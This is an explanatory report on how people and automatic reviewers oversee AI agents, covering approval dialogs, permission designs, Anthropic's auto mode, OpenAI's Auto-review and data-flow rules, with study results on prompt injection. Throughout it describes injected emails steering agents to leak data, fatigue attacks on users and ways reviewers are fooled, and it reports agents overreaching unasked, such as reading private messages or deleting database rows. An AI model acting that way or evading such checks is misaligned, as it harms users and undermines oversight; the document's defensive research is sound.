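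In the scenario where the auditor may receive only summary totals, the ledger shows that restriction word for word at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the proposed email would send it to the auditor. The user can open the log entries that support this. The ledger doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user still has to judge that.

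| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact inputs | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better dialogs can evidently help a good deal, and most of the improvement came from the facts themselves. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the plain log, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either interface. Even with the ledger, volunteers who had nothing else to do approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

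The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequence. A real product would first have to work out the consequence itself, and Hossain and colleagues' monitor sometimes missed it. Given the earlier figures for asking, detecting violations and accepting a refusal, the ledger would stop about 60 percent of injected actions, compared with 40 percent for the conventional prompt.

People also took 17 seconds longer per decision with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and that time costs about 9 cents at $20 an hour. If a harmful action causes a $200 loss, as in the earlier example, the extra time is worth its cost only when more than about one request in 660 is harmful. A company would do better to show such a dialog only for the few actions that could do serious damage than for every change to a note.

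### Permissions with limits

A user who clicks "Always allow" usually approves much more than the action on the screen. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between the host application and the tool servers and offers narrower choices. When an agent tries to search for prices, for example, the user can allow searches only in the current file, or anywhere in the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again, whereas an ordinary "Always allow" for the search tool would cover that search too.

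ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties:

φ = (source, destination, sensitivity, effects)

The four properties are where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and whether the call reads, changes or deletes something. Each property is ordered from narrower to broader. A new call runs without asking the user if an approved call is at least as broad on every property. Users can also limit a permission to particular files or recipients, so permission to email the plumber wouldn't cover an email to a stranger.

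Sixteen people tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Each did three tasks with it and three with the usual "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited "Always Allow" in 13.3 percent with the usual buttons. The limited permissions covered 41.9 percent of tool calls, which then ran without a dialog. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

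Li and colleagues conclude that the limited permissions improved security, but they don't report how often participants approved the harmful steps, which appeared in four of the six tasks. In one of those tasks, the agent sent a project update to the right people and then emailed confidential revenue figures to outsiders. ConLeash gives the user a chance to stop the second email.

The main benefit of ConLeash is therefore that it asks for approval when a standing permission would have let the action through. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions recorded by six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 steps that went beyond an earlier permission, while "Always Allow" flagged none. People may not read the extra dialogs, though, since 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

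ConLeash also slows the agent down. Li and colleagues report that checking a call against the permissions takes 8.2 milliseconds, but a language model first needs 4.69 seconds to describe the call, unless the system has prepared the description in advance. Their threat model excludes malicious tool servers, so the results don't show how well ConLeash works against a server that tries to mislead that language model.

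### Rules written in advance

Users could also decide before the agent starts, when no task is on hold for their answer. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this idea, meaning that Yan filed the planned measures and analysis before collecting the data. Of the 121 people who completed the study, 113 remained after exclusions under preset rules. None worked in the software industry.

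Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model let some actions run and asked the user about the rest, which included all seven cases of overreach. People in the last group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

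| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Dialogs per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, an adjusted 20.1 percentage points less than the group that saw every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). Their difference from the middle group was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Every group let nearly all the required actions go ahead, so the stricter groups weren't just refusing everything.

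The rules gave little protection because participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the dialogs appeared, they approved 67 percent of the overreach, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Part of this gap could arise because people who chose "never" saw no dialog, which left the more lenient ones to answer. But this can't explain all of it, because when everyone is counted, including those with "allow" and "never" rules, 19 of the 35 rule writers let the agent read private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 people who saw every action.

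None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two kinds of overreach without losing anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. The other 25 couldn't know the tasks in advance, so keeping the choice open probably seemed sensible.

The experiment can't show why the rule writers were more lenient when the dialogs appeared. They may have assumed that their rules had already filtered out the bad requests. They reported as much control over the agent as the other groups, which is a reason not to treat the good ratings for ConLeash as evidence of safety.

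The study has two limitations. Yan at first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the rules group. The result was similar without them, although that left only 16 people in the rules group. The four categories were also very broad. Yan suggests that a product could learn from repeated approvals and propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a specific person. Such rules would resemble the limited permissions in ConLeash.

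A real product would also have to work out which category each tool belongs to. Yan used fixed categories in the experiment and tested an automatic classifier separately. A "never" rule based on that classifier would have missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked.

### A limited supply of attention

In Yan's experiment, the group that saw 10 dialogs was no stricter about overreach than the group that saw 18. But even 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens over longer sessions by treating the user's attention as a budget. Once the user has seen a certain number of requests, every needless one reduces the chance of catching the next dangerous one. Turan writes the user's reliability as

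r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the user has reviewed, C is the number they can review before tiring, s is how much their reliability drops with each request after that, and r_min is their lowest possible reliability. Turan sets s to 0.02 and r_min to 0.2. With a capacity of 25, this imaginary user catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onward.

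Suppose a program gives each action a risk score and asks the user only about those at or above a threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run unseen, while a low one tires the user, who then approves dangerous actions. The best threshold lies in between:

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
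|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the user's fatigue by getting the agent to propose many harmless actions before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a program that asks for approval of 88 percent of routine actions quickly exhausts the user, and after 50 harmless actions the attack succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the program asks for approval of only 26 percent, the same attack never succeeds, although a much longer series of harmless actions would eventually work.

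All of these results come from simulated users. Turan assumed that reliability declines with the number of requests, and acknowledges that this assumption produces the advantage of asking less often. Turan also personally decided which of the 125 actions in the test set were dangerous.

The paper's figure for agreement between reviewers doesn't come from people either. Three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, labeled the 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This statistic is

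κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Real people may well disagree as much about what needs approval, but this result doesn't show that they do.

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which gives Turan's model some support. The experiment also suggests that asking less often has limited benefits. Unlike the user in Turan's model, who starts out perfect, the testers missed most dangerous commands even when they were fresh. If fatigue explains the whole decline, removing every needless request would raise the average tester's refusal rate only from 13.6 percent to about 17 percent, the rate early in a session. People would still need dialogs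 that make the danger easier to see.

### When to interrupt a long task

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, offer a more precise way to decide how often an agent should ask the user to check for ordinary mistakes. They calculate which checkpoints are likely to save the user the most time. Checking after every step is slow, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user then has to find the mistake and wait while the agent redoes the work.

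In a simplified version of their model, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the user has confirmed everything up to step i. The expected time the user still needs is

T(i) = min over j of { c + p^(j−i) × T(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1−p) × [(m−i)d + (j−m+1)w + T(m−1)] }

The next check comes after step j, and the sum runs over every step m, from i+1 to j, at which the first mistake could occur. The user needs time c for a check and d to inspect one step, and the agent needs time w to redo a step. The first part of the formula is the time for the check, the second covers the case where every step is right, and the sum covers the cases where there is a mistake. A program finds the best checkpoints by working backward from the last step, where T = 0.

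Forty-eight people tested the method with simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the scheduled checks. These checks shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late.

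The model fits injected actions poorly because it counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a step that went wrong. An agent can't take back account details it has sent to a thief the way it can replace a wrong item in a shopping cart. An attacker can also target steps where the agent is normally reliable, which is where the model calls for the fewest checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check before every high-stakes action, however reliable the agent seems.

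Asking the user to approve a plan before the work begins would avoid some interruptions, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests. But an agent that reads a planted email halfway through may depart from the approved plan.

### Predicting the user's answer

A product could also ask less often by learning how each user would answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant would give to a tool, participants chose whether to share it always, just this once, not this time, or never.

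Their answers varied greatly with the subject. They chose "always" for 55.6 percent of entertainment requests but only 22.2 percent of finance requests. Nearly everyone agreed about sharing their music history, while opinions on account credentials were almost evenly split. Individuals were also more consistent in some areas than others. About 85 percent of people either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment and smart home tasks, compared with 32 to 44 percent in shopping, finance and travel. An agent therefore can't safely use someone's choices about entertainment to infer what they would allow in finance.

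Wu and colleagues' predictor combines a person's earlier choices with those of similar people. It correctly predicted 85.1 percent of the "always" and "never" answers. People allowed sharing in 69 percent of these cases, so a program that always guessed "yes" would have been right that often. Without any record of the person's choices, the predictor did slightly worse, at 66.9 percent. Even with the record, it would have shared data in about 15 percent of the cases where the person had said never to share it.

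Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when the predictor answered only when its confidence was high, but it then answered just 26 percent of requests. The user would still have to answer the rest, which probably include most of the difficult ones. Accuracy was perfect for about one user in eight, but only 49 percent for a user who shared freely in some areas and refused in others.

A predictor trained on people's choices also learns their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. An injection often works by making a request look necessary, so a predictor that accurately models these users would probably approve the request too.

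Predicting when a user will step in has the same weakness. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. The best model predicted correctly at 85.3 percent of steps whether the person would step in, but always predicting that the person wouldn't would have scored the same, because people usually didn't.

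In a later trial, 16 people used an agent that asked for help only when such a model predicted they would step in. They rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than earlier participants had rated a version without the model. Guo and colleagues measured satisfaction and perceived usefulness, not safety. They also left hands-off users out of the training data because those users never stepped in. An agent that learned from them would never ask them anything, even about an attack.

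### Sessions of an hour or less

Only the ledger trial showed people injected actions, and none of the trials with people followed an effect over weeks:

| Design | Injected actions shown to people | Harmful approvals | Time with each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence ledger | Yes, in prepared scenarios | Fell | About 20 minutes |
| Limited permissions (ConLeash) | No, the agent exceeded its task | Not reported | About 1 hour |
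| Rules written in advance | No, the agent exceeded its task | Rose | About 11 minutes |
| Scheduled checks | No, only ordinary mistakes | Not measured | About 15 minutes |
| Predicted permissions | No, but some requests for unneeded data | Not measured | About 18 minutes |
| Predicted interventions | No | Not measured | 20 web tasks |

Long-term use could affect the designs differently. The ledger always puts its statement in the same place, and half the requests in the trial were unsafe. After a month of harmless requests, people might skip the statement as they skip other warnings. In HAT-Lab's short tasks, people missed most attacks even when an alert interrupted them. Limited permissions could work better over time, because each one leaves the user with fewer questions to read later. But the permissions would also accumulate, and users may forget what they allowed months earlier.

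A longer trial seems feasible, since Vance and colleagues tracked responses to phone permission warnings for three weeks. Researchers could give groups of volunteers different approval dialogs for their own agents and occasionally insert a harmless imitation of an injected request. Volunteers would have to consent in advance, which might make them more careful than usual, but researchers could still compare the designs and see which lose their effect over time.

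## Automatic reviewers and enforced limits in place of the user

A company can also have software approve or deny individual actions in the user's place, instead of improving the approval dialog. The user still decides beforehand what the agent can access and still bears the consequences of its actions. While the agent works, the product notifies the user mainly when the software has blocked something and the agent can't find another way to finish the task.

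### How Claude's auto mode works

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, has two layers. The first is a detector that scans web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions before they reach Claude. If it finds suspicious text, it still lets the text through but adds a warning for Claude to go by what the user asked for.

The second layer reviews actions. In the version Anthropic described for Claude Code in March 2026, the agent can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without this review. A separate model checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning toward blocking. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding.

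This reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or Claude's explanations. An injection in an email therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and if Claude follows the injection, its explanations can't persuade the reviewer to approve the action. In the invoice errand, the reviewer would see a request to record an amount and a due date, followed by an attempt to send account details to an unfamiliar website, which it could block without reading the email.

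This separation often leaves the reviewer unable to tell where information came from. If the user had also asked for the plumber's account number, the reviewer would see the agent write a number into the household note but couldn't tell whether it came from the plumber's invoice or the attacker's email. The separation also seems weaker in the browser. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot there, and a screenshot may contain planted text.

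When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. In Claude Code, three blocks in a row or 20 in a session bring back manual approval. This stops a hijacked agent from trying forever, but it returns the decision to the user, who may be a worse judge than the reviewer. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked. A user who rarely sees an approval dialog might read it more carefully than the testers did.

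### From a preview in March to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plans and still recommended running it in isolated environments. Anthropic intended it mainly for people who would otherwise turn approvals off, and wrote that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action.

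Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). By early December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the newest versions also started terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode on other plans. The rollout to most Claude apps, announced on October 22, brought auto mode to people who don't program. It was still under way in late November, and Enterprise accounts mostly kept manual approval as their default. People with no administrator managing their settings are therefore getting automatic review first.

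The new default also changes what older settings do. In auto mode, a connector tool set to "Needs approval" runs without asking the user unless the reviewer flags the action. To see a dialog every time, the user has to choose "Always ask", a newer setting that not everyone has yet. The user's answer then replaces the automatic check for that tool. Someone who picks "Always ask" for sending email as a precaution may end up less safe if they read dialogs the way the testers did. The setting also covers only the chosen tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking.

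### Reviewers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions that cross the boundary. A second agent can now give or refuse that approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions:

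| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have answered 720 requests instead of three. But the sandbox had already made more than 90% of actions safe enough to skip review. An agent that handles mail would benefit less from a sandbox, because sending a message or changing a shared calendar always has effects outside it.

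Codex's reviewer reads more than Claude's. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which examined both, reports that the Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look up missing facts. This should help it work out where an account number came from, but it also gives planted text a way to reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. In synthetic tests, it refused 99.3 percent of injected actions that would have run an attacker's code, stolen secrets or uploaded data, and 90.3 percent of actions in which the agent overreached without any attacker.

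OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and its limits stay the same. The reviewer can answer requests about connected apps and new websites, but Codex's requests to operate an app on the user's computer by mouse and keyboard still go to the user. ChatGPT's closest equivalent to automatic review is the permission level that lets low-risk actions run without a dialog.

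Google described a similar reviewer for its Chrome agent in December 2025. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Like Claude's reviewer, it reads only information about the action, not the web page. The user still confirms the most sensitive steps.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test agents with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Anthropic reports these success rates:

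| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result shows how resistant the models are, but very little about the reviewer. If the 0.09 percent covers three models that each faced 720 attempts, it amounts to two successes in 2,160, which left the reviewer about two attacks to stop. For Codex, the rates correspond to 137 successes without review and 42 with it, a drop of more than two thirds. The sandbox may account for part of that drop, because Codex had no sandbox in the test without a reviewer.

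The comparison between the companies is also not entirely fair. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, so the test excluded the protections in each company's own browser extension. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the newer models.

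A test by the safety company Apollo Research provides better evidence about the reviewer, because it largely excludes the effect of the model's own resistance. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and checked whether the reviewer would block them. It then showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

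Part of that improvement could be specific to attacks Anthropic had already seen. On a separate set of attacks it hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2 percent of those it used to catch. If the reviewer originally missed 12 percent of this set too, it would now miss close to 8 percent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

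In Anthropic's own tests from March, an earlier version of the reviewer missed nine (17 percent) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far with no attacker involved. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history.

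The same version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, that is about 40 needless blocks per harmful action, compared with about 830 for the volunteers who answered conventional prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study. After a needless block, the agent usually tries again without involving the user.

The reviewer treats the user's messages as authority for Claude's actions. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic by getting Claude to propose particular actions and recording the verdicts. Auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction was in the user's own message. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks Claude to deal with it, the reviewer may therefore treat the stranger's instructions as the user's own. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the reviewer is designed never to approve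 certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks.

### Why the figures from real sessions are hard to compare

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, defined as at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

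Users chose their own mode, so the comparison is not randomized. Auto mode was still optional then, and Anthropic recommended manual review for high-stakes systems. People who followed that advice would have done more of their dangerous work with manual approval, which could produce the difference even if both modes were equally safe. Some manual sessions may also have included commands that users had allowed in advance, so nobody reviewed them.

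The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The reported rates would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged sessions in each mode. It could compare the modes more reliably by randomly assigning new users to one or the other and counting harm in all their sessions.

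All of these figures come from programming. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but it hasn't published comparable results for mail, calendars or shopping. The published rules for Claude Code also cover programming risks, such as deleting cloud storage or publishing code. A reviewer that can identify a company's code repositories can't necessarily judge which strangers should receive someone's tax return.

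### Rules about where data may go

An automatic reviewer is still a model making a judgment, whereas ordinary code enforces data-flow rules, and no wording in an email can change its decision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, explains how this works and measures how often such an agent still has to ask the user.

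Every piece of data gets two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other records who may read it. Anything the agent produces from several pieces of data takes the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. The system then checks each consequential action against one of two rules:

- Trusted action: the agent may act if nothing untrusted influenced its decision.
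- Permitted flow: the agent may send data if every recipient is allowed to read it.

If an action breaks the rule for that tool, the system blocks it or asks the user. In the invoice errand, the emails are untrusted, so once the agent has read one, it can't submit a web form on its own. It can avoid this restriction by leaving the email unread in storage and having an isolated model without tools copy out the amount and the due date.

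Researchers used to judge such systems by how many tasks the agent finished without any approvals, and compared this with unprotected agents that had no such restriction. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this hides the main benefit, which is that the agent can do more by itself. Let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that need a person's approval under the rules, and n the number of tasks. They propose two measures:

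Approval load = Σ vᵢ, over all completed tasks

Completion rate at k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

With k = 0, the second measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection, OpenAI's o3-mini model gave these results:

| Agent | Approval load | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|
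| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Applies data-flow rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also keeps untrusted text in storage (FIDES) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans around the rules (Prudentia) | About 17 | 59.1% |

Kolluri and colleagues' proposed design, Prudentia, gives the model the rules so that it can choose steps that comply. With the newer o4-mini model, this cut the approval load from 36.8 to 19.2, though the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. On a second test, where agents had to comment or vote on websites containing attacks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. Those tasks were easy to protect because the agent could do them without reading what strangers had written.

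Other tasks require the agent to act on a stranger's text. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items. The agent could ask for approval ten times, but Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once, after which the system treats it as trusted. This saves nine dialogs, but if the email also contains hidden instructions, the user has endorsed those too, and the agent can follow them without asking again.

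Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop any harmful action that reached them, but most people in the experiments with planted actions didn't. The rules guarantee that certain actions can't run without approval, but they give no protection after a careless approval. They also depend on correct labels and trustworthy tools, so the guarantee doesn't cover a malicious connector or a poisoned tool description. The rules don't stop the agent's own mistakes either, such as emailing the wrong plumber.

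### The case for keeping people involved

Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in a May 2026 paper, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, that agents can't be secure without human participation. Of the 21 products they surveyed as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write rules. By their count, none used a model to check every action against the user's request.

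Their argument has five parts:

1. Users' requests are too vague to serve as a standard for judging each action.
2. Some of what matters, such as a boundary the user never mentioned, isn't in the request, and no model can work it out.
3. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that guards it.
4. A direct statement from the user, such as a rule limiting the agent to one folder, is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.
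5. Companies working separately have all kept people involved, which suggests that it works.

The last part of the paper's argument no longer holds up well. Claude Code was among the products it covers, and auto mode had been available in preview since March. Auto mode compares actions with the user's request, which is very close to what the paper describes as not yet deployed. The wide use of approval prompts was never strong evidence either. Cookie banners are also widely used, and companies may ask for approval because it is easy to build and gives them a record of consent.

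An attacker can fool an automatic reviewer, as OpenAI's testers found, but the risk depends on the reviewer's design. Claude's reviewer doesn't read tool results, so an attacker would have to influence it through the agent's actions, for instance by getting the agent to copy misleading text into a command. This is harder than writing to the reviewer directly, though Apollo's results show that some harmful actions still get through.

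The first two points are the strongest, because in the March tests the reviewer mostly failed by misjudging what the user had agreed to. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* suggests by its title that stating the limits of the user's permission would help. But only the user can supply those limits, and a better model can't recover a preference the user never expressed.

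A dialog doesn't necessarily supply this information either. If it leaves out the important facts, as the conventional prompt did in the auditor scenario, or the user clicks without reading, the user's approval adds nothing to what the reviewer already had. The fourth point supports rules more than dialogs, because a limit to one folder works even while the user is asleep, whereas approving 50 commands in a row requires them to stay alert.

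Wang, Li and Tian accept much of this. They call current approval methods broken and want models to filter out clearly safe requests, draft rules for users to edit, and ask about unclear instructions before starting work. They would address the complaint that approvals don't scale by redesigning them, as browser makers did with certificate warnings when they simplified the language, showed fewer warnings and made safe choices automatic. An automatic reviewer is also supposed to achieve the last two of these changes.

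The remaining disagreement is about who should decide when a request is unclear and the action could do serious damage. In those cases, asking the user a short question seems better than guessing, provided that such questions are rare and explain what damage the action could do. For the other few hundred actions in a session, the evidence favors the automatic reviewer over the user, at least in programming.

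### Who makes the composition claim now

An automatic reviewer works with whatever tools the user has connected, including a notes server that Anthropic has never examined. The user is therefore no longer the only check on that combination while it runs. Because the reviewer reads a record of calls to different tools, it may detect that private data from one is about to leave through another, which no test of a single connector could show. In Claude Code, however, Anthropic leaves file reads and searches out of that record, so the reviewer may not be able to tell where the data came from.

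This still falls short of a composition claim, because the reviewer judges actions as they come up and doesn't assess beforehand whether a mailbox, a browser and a notes server are acceptably safe together. It also skips most connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", so a setting chosen months ago can exempt part of the combination from review. Anthropic itself warns that the check can miss risky actions and that "no mode replaces your judgment".

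Users now have less information to judge by. They still choose the connectors, and Anthropic still asks them to "carefully assess how much you trust an MCP or website", but they no longer see each action and may learn of a theft only from its consequences. Under the companies' terms, they may still bear the loss.

If an injected action runs in auto mode, the log will record that the company's reviewer allowed it, whereas before it might have recorded the user's click. The company would then find it harder to argue that the user had approved the action, although it could still argue that the user chose the connectors.

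A provider that enforces data-flow rules could promise that certain kinds of data never leave without approval, whatever the user connects. A provider that uses an automatic reviewer could publish its miss rates for ordinary consumer tasks and offer to cover losses from actions the reviewer allowed. The provider can estimate those losses far better than any single user, because it sees how the reviewer performs across millions of sessions.
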